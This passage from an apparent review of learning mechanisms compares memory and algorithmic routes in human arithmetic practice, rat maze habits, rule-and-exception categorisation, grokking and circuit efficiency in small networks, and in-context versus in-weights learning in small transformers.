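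The two models predict different average times. In the race above, one stored instance lowers the average to 1.25 seconds, which is faster than either route alone. If people instead chose one route at the start of each trial, the average with the same two routes would have to lie between 1.5 and 4 seconds. Under this choice model, the times during the shift from calculation to memory are a mixture of times for calculated and remembered answers, and the mixture need not follow a power law even if the times for each kind of answer do.

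To test this, Rickard made up an arithmetic operation that nobody had practised. To solve 4 # 17, for example, you subtract 4 from 17, add 1, and add the result to 17, which gives 31. The main analysis covered 18 people, who each solved the same 12 problems 90 times over five sessions. On a third of the trials, they then reported whether they had calculated or remembered the answer. By about the 60th exposure to each problem, they reported remembering nearly all the answers. For 41% of the problems, the reports changed in a single step from calculation every time to memory every time.

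The overall times did not follow a power law, and the best-fitting power curve overestimated them by a second or more early in practice. When Rickard separated the calculated answers from the remembered ones, the times for each set followed their own power law. One further participant reported calculating almost throughout, and his times fell along a smooth curve. He was among the fastest of the 19 at the beginning and the slowest at the end, so the others had probably gained something he had not. But his calculation also became faster, which Logan's original theory does not allow.

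After practice, people went back to calculating most answers when they saw new problems. They got 28% of the new problems wrong, compared with 2% of the practised ones. They did almost as badly when Rickard moved the blank in a practised problem, so that 4 # 17 = ? became 4 # ? = 31. Both theories can explain this, because a stored answer doesn't help with a problem that doesn't match one in memory. So even when people answer practised problems entirely from memory, they may still calculate the answers to new ones.

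The case for a choice rests partly on people's reports about their own thinking, which Rickard also used to sort the trials. The choice model and the instance theory both explained 94% of the variation, but the choice model needed nine adjustable parameters to the other's five. Its advantage was that its errors did not show the systematic pattern found in the errors from the single curve.

A later dissertation, *The temporal dynamics of strategy execution in cognitive skill learning*, avoided the self-reports by using a task that showed which strategy people used on every trial and how long each step took. The results again favoured a choice between retrieval and the first step of the algorithm. People became slower to start the algorithm just before they first retrieved an item's answer, as expected if the two options were becoming more evenly matched. On some trials they began the algorithm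 and then abandoned it because they had remembered the answer. When the algorithm had only simple perceptual and motor steps, the two routes could partly overlap after the first step. Perhaps people choose between the routes when both need the same limited resource, and otherwise the two can race.

### Faster counting instead of memory

Logan and Rickard both think that control passes to memory, but they disagree about how. Some psychologists doubt that it passes to memory at all. Much of their evidence comes from alphabet arithmetic, in which people check sums such as C + 3 = F. Beginners count through the letters, so each extra letter adds roughly the same amount of time. Someone who remembers the answers should take about as long to check C + 5 as C + 2.

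In 1991, Logan and Klapp trained eight people on such sums for 12 days. The extra time per letter fell from 486 milliseconds to 45. People recite the alphabet silently at about 115 milliseconds per letter, so 45 seemed too fast for counting, and the researchers concluded that people were now recalling the answers from memory.

Sums with 5, the largest number in the experiment, had become faster than sums with 4, and this lowered the slope. For example, if adding 2, 3 and 4 takes 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 seconds, the time rises by 200 milliseconds per letter. If adding 5 takes 1.3 seconds, the best straight line through all four points rises by only 110 milliseconds per letter.

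Thevenot, Dewi and colleagues, in *Scrutinizing Patterns of Solution Times in Alphabet-arithmetic Tasks Favors Counting over Retrieval*, repeated the experiment with 19 adults over 25 sessions and found the same drop for sums with 5. Without those sums, the slope was 536 milliseconds per letter in the first session and 217 in the last, which is still long enough to count. Six participants never showed the drop, and after 300 exposures to each problem their times still rose by 265 milliseconds per letter, as if they were counting. Six others settled into solving sums with 5 faster, probably because they had deliberately memorised them. The remaining seven were inconsistent.

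Another supposed sign of a shift to memory is also in doubt. Someone who checks A + 4 = D by counting could stop at D and reject the sum, whereas A + 4 = F takes at least one more step. An earlier researcher found that people rejected the first kind of sum faster at the start of training but not at the end, and took this as evidence that they had stopped counting. Dewi, Bagnoud and Thevenot (2021), in *Automatization through Practice*, report that people do not stop early. They suggest that people could reject some of the false sums without counting, since B is obviously not three letters after A. If people don't stop early even at the start of training, the fact that they don't at the end is no evidence of a shift to memory.

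A slope above zero doesn't prove that people are counting every time, though, because average times alone cannot distinguish faster counting from a mixture of counting and remembering. In 1972, Groen and Parkman explained the slope of 20 milliseconds in adults' ordinary addition as such a mixture. If adults remember 95% of the answers and count the rest at a child's speed of 400 milliseconds per step, the average slope is 0.05 × 400 = 20. By the same arithmetic, people who counted at their original 536 milliseconds per step on 40% of trials would show a slope of 214, almost exactly what Thevenot and colleagues observed.

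More recently, *A Computational Model of Basic Addition Solving* (2026) described a model in which practice both speeds up counting and strengthens memories of the answers. On each problem, the model uses whichever method it predicts will be quicker. It reproduced the finding that adults memorise the larger problems first, which makes sense because counting takes longest on those. It also reproduced an experiment in which people relied more on memory if they had trained on every other letter (A, C, E) than if they had trained on neighbouring ones. In both the model and the data, counting and retrieval coexisted at the end of learning. Researchers still disagree about ordinary addition. Andras and Macizo (2026), in *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children*, interpret children's solution times as reflecting a shift from counting to memory.

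Carefully chosen new problems could help show whether a person is counting faster or recalling stored answers. Counting out C + 4 includes the steps from D to E and from E to F, which are the same steps needed for D + 2. Faster counting should therefore also speed up D + 2, even if the person has never seen that sum, whereas a stored answer to C + 4 would not help.

### Numbing one route in a maze

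Rats allow a more direct test, because researchers can intervene in the brain and see from the rat's choice of path which mechanism controlled its behaviour. In *Place vs. Response Learning*, Goodman (2021) traces the test to a dispute in the 1940s. Edward Tolman held that a rat in a maze learns where the food is, while followers of Clark Hull held that it learns a habit, such as turning right at the junction.

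The maze has four arms in the shape of a plus sign. In one version, every training run starts in the north arm, and the food is always in the west arm. A rat can succeed by going to the place where the food is or by turning right. On a test run, the rat starts in the south arm instead. Going to the old place now requires a left turn, while a right turn leads to the east arm. The test run is a conflict input, and "turn right" is a shortcut that worked in training only because the start never changed.

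Tolman's experiments suggested that rats learn places more readily, but other laboratories found the opposite. According to Goodman, the dispute ended when researchers recognised that either kind of learning can dominate, depending on factors such as the amount of training, what the rat can see from the maze and how stressed it is.

In *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus With Lidocaine Differentially Affects Expression of Place*, Packard and McGaugh (1996) used this maze to find out what happens to place learning when a habit takes over. They tested rats on day 8 and again on day 16, with more training in between. Shortly before each test, they injected lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, into either the hippocampus, which supports memory for places, or the caudate nucleus, which supports habits such as turning. Other rats received salt water as a control.

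| Injection before the test | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Salt water | went to the old place | made the old turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | no preference | made the old turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | went to the old place | went to the old place |

The rats given salt water changed from place to turn as training went on, but the habit had not replaced their memory of the place. Their behaviour alone could not show this. The evidence comes from the rats with a numbed caudate nucleus, which went to the old place on day 16 within minutes of the injection, with no chance to learn anything new. If their place memory had faded, they should have shown no preference, like the rats with a numbed hippocampus on day 8. By day 16, the place memory governed the rats' choice only when the experimenters numbed the caudate nucleus.

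Numbing the hippocampus on day 8 disabled the place route, but the rats did not fall back on the turn, so the habit was probably still too weak to guide them. By day 16 the habit could guide them without the hippocampus. This suggests that the turning route grew stronger, rather than that a gate switched between two finished routes. But a gate that still blocked the habit on day 8 would give the same result. A choice between two arms also cannot show whether the place route still favoured the other arm on day 16 or had no influence.

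The four lidocaine results amount to a double dissociation. They have some advantages over the cases of brain-damaged readers, because the researchers chose the injection sites and a temporary anaesthetic leaves the brain little time to reorganise. Suddenly silencing one region can still disturb others, as the work on zebra finches showed. But a general disturbance would probably have made the rats choose at random rather than return to the place where they used to find food.

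Practice has a different effect here than in Logan's theory, where people return to the algorithm for a new problem because a stored answer to 4 # 17 doesn't apply to it. A habit of turning right at the junction can apply wherever the rat starts, so it still produces a response when the start changes, and by day 16 the rat follows it. Extra training therefore gave control to the mechanism that fails on the test. The off-distribution behaviour of a well-practised mechanism seems to depend a good deal on how specific its trigger is.

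### Extrapolating a rule past an exception

In some tasks people have to use both a rule and a memory for exceptions from the start. In *Learning of Categories Composed of Rules and Exceptions*, Erickson and Kruschke (1996) asked people to sort items that varied along two dimensions, which we can picture as the height of a rectangle and the position of a vertical line inside it. Most items followed a simple rule on one dimension, for instance that tall rectangles belong to one category and short ones to another. Two items broke the rule and had their own labels, so people had to memorise them.

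In the first experiment, the training items excluded the most extreme values. Some of the extreme items shown later were more similar to an exception than to any regular item, so someone who sorts new items by their similarity to remembered ones should give them the exception's label. People instead applied the rule, even though these items were outside the range they had trained on.

This is awkward for exemplar models, in which people store only individual examples (exemplars) and compare new items with them. These models usually make similarity fall off exponentially with distance:

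$$s = e^{-cd}$$

where *d* is the distance between two items and *c* is the sensitivity, which sets how quickly similarity fades. In a simple version, the probability of a label is its share of the total similarity. Suppose that a new item lies 2 units from an exception and 3 units from the only regular item near enough to matter. With *c* = 1, the similarities are 0.135 and 0.050, so the exception's label gets 73%. Moving the new item further away from both by the same amount leaves this share unchanged. ALCOVE, a network model that learns from exemplars and had done well on many other sorting tasks, could not reproduce what people did.

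Erickson and Kruschke's alternative, which they later named ATRIUM, has a rule module, an exemplar module and a gate. It mixes the modules' answers:

$$P(\text{label}) = g \, P_{\text{exemplar}}(\text{label}) + (1-g) \, P_{\text{rule}}(\text{label})$$

The gate sets *g*, the exemplar module's share of the decision, to a value between 0 and 1. Its input comes from the units that represent remembered items. During training, it learns to raise *g* when the unit for an exception is active, because the rule gives the wrong answer for that item, and to lower *g* for regular items.

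Some invented numbers illustrate how this produces rule-following beyond the trained range. When a known exception appears, its unit is fully active and *g* might be 0.9. If the exemplar module is 95% sure of the exception's label, that label gets 0.9 × 95%, or about 86%. A more extreme item activates the same unit only weakly, so *g* might fall to 0.2. If the exemplar module still favours the exception at 73%, as in the calculation above, the exception's label gets 0.2 × 73%, or about 15%. The rule then governs the response, although the exemplar module keeps a little influence.

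The gate also controls how much each module learns from a trial. At first the exemplar module has little influence, so it learns little about the exceptions. As it improves, the gate gives it more weight and it learns faster. This feedback can explain why people learned the exceptions slowly at first and then quickly, an S-shaped curve that ALCOVE also failed to reproduce. Memory for examples affected the regular items too. In a second experiment, people generalised the rule more reliably when they had seen its instances more often, which a rule alone cannot explain.

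Psychologists who prefer exemplar models replied that similarity is not fixed. Attention to one dimension makes differences along it count for more, and sensitivity may change as people learn. They claimed only that an account simpler than one with two systems might be enough, not that theirs was better. A later version of their model gave each remembered item its own sensitivity. If the exception in the example above has a sensitivity of 3 and the regular item keeps a sensitivity of 1, the similarities become 0.0025 and 0.050, and the regular label gets 95%. If people treat exceptions as narrow cases and regular items as broad ones, they will appear to follow a rule beyond the trained range without having stored one.

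Denton, Kruschke and Erickson (2008), in *Rule-based extrapolation*, tested the exemplar model with separate sensitivities in a new experiment. People again extended the rule past the exceptions. The model could not account for the results, and a model with both rules and exemplars did better. This rules out only one flexible exemplar model, but the fits so far favour two routes with a gate for tasks of this kind.

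The materials also affect which route people use. *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization* reports that people rely on rules when items are easy to confuse and on remembered examples when the items are distinct. It proposes that learners start with rules and may come to rely on examples as they learn which features tell the items apart.

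## Lookup table and algorithm in small networks trained on arithmetic

Researchers who train a small network on arithmetic can read every weight, whereas psychologists have to infer a person's routes from answers, errors and response times. The researchers can also repeat the training with fewer examples or with wrong labels to see which route the network then uses. Most use modular addition, as in the worked example where 8 + 4 gave 2, but with a larger modulus. A modulus of 113 gives 12,769 ordered pairs, few enough to test every one.

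### Grokking

A network trained on some of these pairs soon gets all of them right while still getting most of the others wrong. If training continues long after that point, the network may start to get the others right too. Alethea Power and colleagues reported this delayed generalisation in 2021 and called it grokking.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what changes inside the network. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs. It learned those quickly, but its accuracy on the rest stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, then rose to nearly 100%. They trained it with weight decay, a penalty for large weights, and networks trained without this or a similar penalty did not grok. With enough training pairs, accuracy on the seen and unseen pairs rose together.

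The finished network adds by rotation. On a clock, 10 + 3 gives 1 because a turn of ten hours followed by a turn of three hours ends at one o'clock. The network likewise represents each number *a* by an angle *w*ₖ*a*, where *w*ₖ = 2π*k*/113. The frequency *k* is the number of times the sequence from 0 to 112 winds around the circle. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines those of the two inputs with a familiar identity:

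$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

Here *x* and *y* are the angles of the two inputs. A matching identity gives the sine of their sum. The logit of each possible answer *c* is then approximately

$$z_c = \sum_k \beta_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

where *β*ₖ is the weight of each frequency. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens when *c* is the correct answer.

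One frequency would not be enough, because some wrong answer would always score 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. This network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weights, the correct answer scores 5, while an answer one too high scores about −2, because most of the five waves are negative there. The formula explained 95% of the variation in the network's logits. Ablating any of the five frequencies clearly raised the loss, but ablating everything else lowered it by 70%.

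### An algorithm hidden by the table

The algorithm uses only five frequencies, but a table of memorised answers should be spread over all of them. Nanda and colleagues used this difference to estimate how well each mechanism would do alone at every stage of training. For the algorithm, they computed the restricted loss, which is the loss when only those five frequencies are kept in the logits. For the table, they computed the excluded loss, which is the loss on the training pairs when those five are removed.

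| Passes through the training data | Algorithm alone | Table alone | Whole network on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | poor | improves | poor |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | starts to improve | gets worse | poor |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | keeps improving | levels off | suddenly improves |

In the middle period, the losses on the training pairs and on unseen pairs both stayed flat, even though the network was coming to rely on the algorithm for the training pairs. It still answered unseen pairs badly because, as *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains, noise from the memorised answers interfered with the algorithm. The table had no stored answer for an unseen pair, but its weights still raised some of the logits. In the worked example the table added nothing for unseen pairs, but here it added enough to determine the network's answers to them. Those answers suddenly improved when weight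 decay removed the table, long after the algorithm was in place.

These measures have two weaknesses. Nanda and colleagues identified the five frequencies from the finished network, so they could not have used them to predict when grokking would happen. The table's share is only the remainder after the algorithm's formula is fitted, because nobody has worked out how these networks store individual pairs. Since the table and the algorithm both raise the same logit on training pairs, this split can attribute some of the table's effect to the algorithm.

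### Circuit efficiency

Weight decay can remove the table only if the network can manage with smaller weights when it uses the algorithm. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, turned this idea into a theory that makes testable predictions. With weight decay, training minimises a sum of two terms:

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

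Here ‖*θ*‖ is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The first term keeps falling as the correct logit grows, even after the network gets the answer right, because the network becomes more confident. The second term rises with the weight norm.

A route's efficiency is the size of the logit it produces per unit of weight norm. When two routes give the right answers on the training data, the network can lower its loss by weakening the less efficient one and strengthening the other. The theory explains grokking if the algorithm, which generalises, is more efficient than the lookup table but slower to learn. The network then relies on the table first, and the algorithm gradually replaces it.

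Varma and colleagues checked this reasoning in a simulation with two fixed sets of answers, a general set that was correct everywhere and another that was correct only on the training data. Training adjusted only the strength of each set. When the general set was more efficient but slower to learn, the test loss fell late, as in grokking. When the general set was less efficient, the test loss never fell. When both sets were learned equally fast, the test loss fell immediately.

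The theory also explains why the algorithm should be the more efficient route when there are many training pairs. If we add a pair to the training set, the algorithm already answers it correctly and nothing has to change, but the table needs extra weight to store it. Suppose that, for a logit of a given size, the table needs 0.01 units of weight norm per stored pair and the algorithm needs 10 units regardless. The two cost the same when

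$$0.01 \times D = 10, \quad \text{so} \quad D = 1{,}000 \text{ pairs}$$

The algorithm needs 10 units whether there are 300 pairs or 4,000. With 300 pairs the table needs 3 units, so weight decay favours the table and the network should never grok. With 4,000 pairs the table needs 40 units, so weight decay favours the algorithm. The table's actual size need not grow linearly with the number of pairs, but any steady growth would eventually make it larger than the algorithm.

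To measure how large the weights must be for each mechanism, Varma and colleagues trained networks that had only a lookup table or only the algorithm. They got pure tables by training on random labels, which follow no rule. They got nearly pure algorithms by using large training sets and checking that over 95% of the logits' size came from the rotation formula. To produce logits of a given size, the tables needed larger weights when they stored more pairs, but the algorithms did not. Efficiency varied a good deal between runs, and some tables could be more efficient than the algorithm.

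### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If the number of training pairs determines which route needs smaller weights, removing pairs should reverse grokking. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the pairs until they answered perfectly, then continued training them on only a subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other pairs fell to nearly zero, while accuracy on the subset stayed at 100%. They called this ungrokking. It happened at almost the same subset size whatever the strength of the weight decay, as the theory predicts, because that strength does not affect which route needs smaller weights. They found similar reversals in several other arithmetic and algebraic tasks.

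The network lost the algorithm even though the second round of training contained nothing new and the algorithm gave the right answer for every remaining pair. A small lookup table replaced it because the table was more efficient. This differs from the common kind of forgetting, in which a network loses old skills when it learns something new. Further training on a narrow set of examples can therefore change which mechanism governs other inputs, even if none of those examples contradicts the original mechanism.

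The theory's prediction is less definite near the crossing point. If doubling a route's logit takes twice the weight norm, the squared-norm penalty quadruples, so the total penalty is lower when both routes contribute. For example, if the table needs twice the weight norm of the algorithm for the same logit, the penalty is lowest when the algorithm supplies 80% of the logit and the table 20%. In a network with several layers, small increases in the weights multiply from layer to layer, so doubling the logit may raise the penalty so little that it is lowest when one route supplies the whole logit.

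Varma and colleagues ran 200 networks with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs, where they expected the lookup table and the algorithm to be closely matched. At least six networks ended with middling accuracy on unseen pairs (83% in one example), a result they called semi-grokking. Many others stayed at a middling level for millions of passes before generalising fully, and one remained at about 55% for ten million. The researchers suspect that many of the semi-grokked networks would have reached full accuracy with longer training, so some of these mixtures may be slow transitions.

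A single crossing point is also too simple, because the number of training pairs does not decide the outcome alone. One network that started from random weights reached about 70% accuracy on unseen pairs with roughly 2,000 training pairs, while networks that had already grokked fell to that level only when the subset was down to 800 to 1,000 pairs. An algorithm already in place seems to survive on less data than it takes to form one. Varma and colleagues call the critical size "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which versions of each route the network finds.

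The theory also depends on weight decay, but some networks grok without it, although more slowly. Varma and colleagues suggest that training without weight decay also favours efficient routes, but more weakly. That is plausible, but their experiments did not test it.

### Wrong labels

When all the labels are correct, a network that has learned the algorithm no longer needs the table. If some labels are wrong, it can fit the training data perfectly only by memorising the exceptions. Liu and Lu trained two-layer networks on half of the pairs, with up to 80% of the training labels wrong. Networks that were large enough learned all the wrong labels, but at the highest noise level they answered unseen pairs poorly and seemed to have learned very little besides a table.

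Liu and Lu then filtered the weights. For each neuron, they found the strongest frequency in its output weights, kept that frequency in its input and output weights, and deleted the rest. Even when 80% of the training labels were wrong, the filtered network answered unseen pairs almost perfectly. A network built from the deleted parts mostly reproduced the wrong labels. The original network therefore contained a nearly perfect algorithm, but the memorised labels obscured it.

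The phases of the waves in each neuron are good evidence that training, not the filter, produced the algorithm. A wave's phase is the point in the cycle where it starts. The algorithm works only if the phases of a neuron's two input waves add up to the phase of its output wave. They nearly did, although the match was worse when more labels were wrong. The filter makes every neuron periodic, but it does not set these phases.

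Recovering the rule depended on knowing what it looked like. When Liu and Lu instead ranked whole neurons by importance and kept only the top ones, accuracy improved much less, because the same neurons also stored wrong labels. They also applied a simpler filter to a transformer, keeping the 20 strongest frequencies in its final set of weights. This reduced accuracy on the wrong labels from 100% to 36.8% and raised accuracy on unseen pairs from 76.8% to 87.8%.

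### When one model can learn rules and facts

A model that learns a rule and its exceptions may learn both poorly. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses when a model can learn both well, using a task simple enough to solve mathematically. Each example is a long list of random numbers. The rule labels most examples by whether a certain weighted sum of the numbers is positive. A fraction *ε* of the labels are "facts" decided by a coin toss. A successful model must recall the facts and apply the rule to new examples.

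A linear model, which has one weight per input number, cannot fit both the rule and the facts. If its weights match the rule, it gets only half the facts right, and any change that fits the facts better moves the weights away from the rule. Fitting both requires more capacity than the rule alone needs.

Farné and colleagues therefore study kernel regression, which compares each new example with all the training examples and combines their labels according to how similar they are. The similarity function is called the kernel. For very long lists of numbers, any kernel in the broad class they consider behaves like

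$$K(\rho) = \mu_1^2\,\rho + \mu_\star^2\,\rho^2$$

where *ρ* is the overlap between two examples, 1 for an exact repeat and close to 0 for unrelated ones. At an overlap of 0.03, *ρ*² is only 0.0009. The squared term therefore has almost no effect on new examples but a large effect when a training example comes back, so it can store facts without much disturbing the rule. The linear term learns the rule.

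The balance between the terms matters. When the model minimises squared error, the best balance is

$$\left(\frac{\mu_\star}{\mu_1}\right)^2 = \frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1$$

This gives 0.94 when 10% of the labels are facts and 5.28 when half are. At this balance and with almost no penalty on the weights, the model recalls every fact and learns the rule as well as any kernel regression of this type can. If the linear term is stronger, the model needs a larger penalty to learn the rule best, and that penalty makes it forget facts. If the squared term is stronger, the model can still recall all the facts but learns the rule less well.

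Even with the best balance, the kernel model eventually needs four times as much data to halve its error on new examples, whereas an ideal learner that only has to find the rule needs about twice as much. Nobody yet knows whether a network that learns its own internal features can match the ideal learner and still recall the facts.

Farné and colleagues found that learned features help with photographs. Their networks had to learn a rule, telling cats from dogs, and memorise random labels for 1,228 pictures of cars. With fixed random features, the version best at telling cats from dogs failed to memorise many of the car labels. With features learned by a four-layer network, the best version memorised all of them. But cars look very different from cats and dogs, which may make it easier to separate the memorised facts from the rule than in arithmetic, where mislabelled sums are mixed with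 correct ones.

### Memory that depends on the algorithm

The kernel model has separate terms for rule and memory, but Du and colleagues found that the two were more closely connected in small transformers. In the questions about Adam's mentor, recalling a wrong answer relied partly on the steps for working out the right one. They also studied networks that learned to add four-digit numbers with 5% of the training answers wrong.

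These networks learned the rule first. By step 4,000 of training, the network gave the correct sum for nearly all the mislabelled problems, although it had seen only wrong answers to them. After step 5,000, it began to switch to the memorised answers. This is the reverse of the order in grokking, so the algorithm is not always slower to learn than the table.

After memorising a wrong sum, the network often still computed part of the correct one, then replaced it with the memorised answer. Du and colleagues applied the network's final readout to the residual stream at earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens, to see what the network would answer if it stopped there. They looked only at the first digit of the answer. One layer before the end, the readout gave the correct digit for about half the mislabelled problems and the memorised digit for about 10%. After the last layer, it gave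 the memorised digit almost every time.

For addition, the replacement came from small changes to neurons that already took part in adding. One neuron responded to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000, both before and after the network memorised the wrong labels. Its activity changed mainly for 3536 + 4028, where it dropped from 2.07 to 0.18. This helped the network give the memorised answer, 6108, instead of the correct one, 7564. Patching the higher feed-forward layers' activity from before memorisation into the network after memorisation sharply reduced recall of the wrong labels and hardly affected answers to new sums.

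Ablating two attention heads that read the first digits of the numbers harmed new sums more than memorised answers, while ablating two heads that read the second digits did the opposite. This resembles a double dissociation, but both ablations harmed memory by about the same amount, so it was not a true crossover. The result also has a simpler explanation than separate routes, because the first digit of a sum depends mainly on the first digits of the two numbers, whereas recognising a particular mislabelled problem takes the other digits too.

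### Two algorithms for the same sum

Two algorithms can also compete for the same task. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on addition modulo 59 and found that some used a method they call the Pizza instead of the rotation method, which they call the Clock. Both methods place the numbers on a circle. The Clock adds the two angles, which requires multiplying values from the two inputs. The Pizza takes the midpoint of the two points and reads the answer from the slice of the circle that contains it.

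The Pizza has a blind spot. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both midpoints are at the centre even though the sums are 8 and 10. The formula for the Pizza's logits is the Clock's multiplied by an extra factor:

$$\left|\cos\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|$$

On a clock face this factor is 0.97 for numbers one hour apart, 0.26 for numbers five hours apart and 0 for opposite numbers. Researchers can therefore tell the algorithms apart even when the network makes no errors, by checking whether the correct answer's logit depends on the distance between the inputs.

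In a network that used the Pizza algorithm, keeping only one circle gave 32.8% accuracy and keeping three gave 91.4%. Each circle has a different frequency, so the pairs of inputs that the algorithm handles poorly differ from circle to circle, and combining several circles compensates for these weaknesses. The network also had three other circles that suited the difficult pairs, but they reached only 16.7% accuracy on their own and contributed little to its answers. Zhong and colleagues suspect that these circles are left over from an earlier stage of training.

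It is less certain whether one network can run both algorithms at once. Networks tended to use the Pizza when they had little or no variable attention and the Clock when they had more. The measurements changed continuously between the two, so Zhong and colleagues suggest that some networks use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. However, the parallel routes they demonstrated were copies of the Pizza. The number of distinct algorithms also depends on the level of description, since *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats both as versions of a single, more abstract algorithm.

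### From small networks to large models

The unseen pairs in modular addition are a random sample from the same finite table as the training pairs, so the experiments show only which mechanism governs new in-distribution inputs, not off-distribution ones. A Clock network and a Pizza network that both score 100% give the same answer on every possible input, so no input can distinguish them by their answers.

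Experiments on small networks show that a trained network can contain a nearly perfect algorithm that isn't apparent from its answers, and that further training on fewer examples can make a lookup table determine the answers again. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens in large models, because grokking took thousands of passes through a few thousand examples, whereas language models are usually trained on most of their text only a few times.

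Varma and colleagues also note that their theory depends on a clear gap between an inefficient table that is learned quickly and an efficient algorithm that is learned slowly. A language model has many mechanisms that each handle part of the task, such as spelling, grammar or facts, and these probably differ widely in learning speed and efficiency. None of them fits the training data perfectly alone, which makes efficiency harder to define. Varma and colleagues still suggest that efficiency may help explain why some transformers keep using information in the prompt while others come to rely on answers stored in their weights.

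The methods are harder to transfer than the general idea. Nanda and colleagues needed extensive manual work to understand one small network, and both their measures and Liu and Lu's filter rely on the rotation formula. Large models sometimes have similar compact, general circuits, such as the one that Llama-3.1-8B reuses for adding numbers, months and weekdays, according to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026). For most tasks, though, researchers do not know in advance what form the algorithm takes, so failing to extract one would be weak evidence that the model has only memorised its answers.

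## Stored knowledge and inference from context in small transformers

The networks that learned modular addition received only two numbers as input, so everything else they needed for the task had to be stored in their weights. A language model can also use its prompt, which may contain the answer or examples that imply it. Given the prompt "blick red, dax green, blick", a model that never saw these invented words in training can still continue with "red" by copying the word that followed "blick" earlier. If the training text had always paired "blick" with "blue", the stored association would favour "blue" over the "red" in the prompt.

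A transformer can infer a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights (in-context learning), or recall knowledge that training stored in its weights (in-weights learning). The first route is algorithmic, while the second relies on memorisation. Researchers have studied which route transformers with one or two layers use, controlling how much there is to memorise.

### The induction head

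The best-understood mechanism for in-context learning is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. It needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which writes into each position a record of the token just before it. In "blick red ... blick", the position of "red" therefore records that "blick" came before. At the final "blick", the induction head attends to the position with that record and raises the logit of "red". Pretrained language models also have induction heads, along with concept induction heads, which copy a word's meaning rather than its exact tokens.

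The induction head needs the other head's records, and nothing else uses those records, so neither head is much use alone. This may be why networks trained on such tasks often make no progress for a long time and then improve abruptly.

### The flipped-label test

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer, with attention heads but no feed-forward layers, to label handwritten characters. The data had 12,800 character classes with 20 images each, and every class kept the same label throughout training. Each training sequence showed two labelled images, followed by a query image from the same class as one of them. The network could answer correctly either by copying the label from the matching image or by using what it had stored about the class.

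Four off-distribution test sets pull these strategies apart. Suppose that training paired character X with label 24 and character Y with label 25, and that the query is an X:

| Test set | Labelled images in the prompt | What can produce the expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| New labels | X with 0, Y with 1 | only copying from the matching image |
| No match | two other characters with their usual labels | only recall from the weights |
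| Label without its image | two other characters, one of them carrying label 24 | recall, or stored knowledge that picks out 24 from the labels shown |
| Flipped labels | X with 25, Y with 24 | copying gives 25, stored knowledge gives 24 |

The first three sets show whether a strategy is present. Only the inputs with flipped labels are conflict inputs, so only they show which strategy governs behaviour. The researchers scored the network's choice between the two labels in the prompt on a scale from 0, if it always followed the training labels, to 1, if it always followed the prompt.

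Early in training the score rose to a peak, where copying dominated. It then fell through 0.5, where the two strategies were evenly matched, and ended at 0. The strategies coexisted from roughly 3 million to 20 million training sequences. The training task did not require the change, because both strategies give the same answers on it.

Surprisingly, the strategy that took over used stored knowledge to choose among the labels in the prompt but could hardly ever produce a label that was absent. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning. When the right label was in the prompt but attached to the wrong image, the network chose correctly 98.7% of the time. On the no-match set, even a run 16 times as long reached only 0.08% accuracy, where guessing gives 0.008%. An experimenter who ran only the no-match test would have concluded that the network had memorised almost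 nothing.

### Rivals that share a layer

The change in mechanism happened almost entirely in the first layer. While copying dominated, first-layer heads acted as previous-token heads, so each label carried information about its image. Later, these heads attended from each label to itself. The second-layer heads changed little. They still found the label that fitted the query and copied it to the output.

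Singh and colleagues combined weights from different points in the same training run. When they gave earlier versions of the network the second layer from the end of training, its behaviour hardly changed, except at the very start, and copying still rose and fell at the same points in training. When they froze the first layer at a given point, the balance between the strategies stayed as it was at that point. Ablating the second layer would therefore damage both strategies, and an experimenter could easily mistake them for a single strategy.

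Sharing a layer also helped copying to develop. Singh and colleagues trained a fresh network on sequences with reshuffled labels, so that only copying could work, and it made no progress for a long time. When they gave it the second layer from the end of the ordinary run, it learned to copy quickly. That layer might have been useful only because of the earlier copying phase, so they repeated the test with second layers from a network trained on data where copying never helped. Layers taken after about 10 to 32 million sequences still worked, but earlier and later ones did not. Copying thus emerged more easily when it was not the only strategy available. They call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition", a term from game theory.

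The stored strategy did not need help from copying to develop. Blocking the first-layer heads from attending to the previous token kept copying from ever appearing, but the stored strategy developed much as it had without the block.

A small mathematical model reproduces the rise and fall. In simplified notation, training minimises

$$L = (L_{\text{copy}} + \mu)\,L_{\text{stored}} + \alpha\,C$$

where the first two losses measure how far each strategy is from complete, and *C* is a penalty that grows when the first-layer parts of both are active. The strategies share their remaining parts. The stored strategy has more numbers of its own to learn, so it is slower. If *μ* is zero, perfecting either strategy brings the product to zero, and the faster one wins for good. If *μ* is above zero, perfect copying still leaves some loss, and the slower strategy eventually displaces it.

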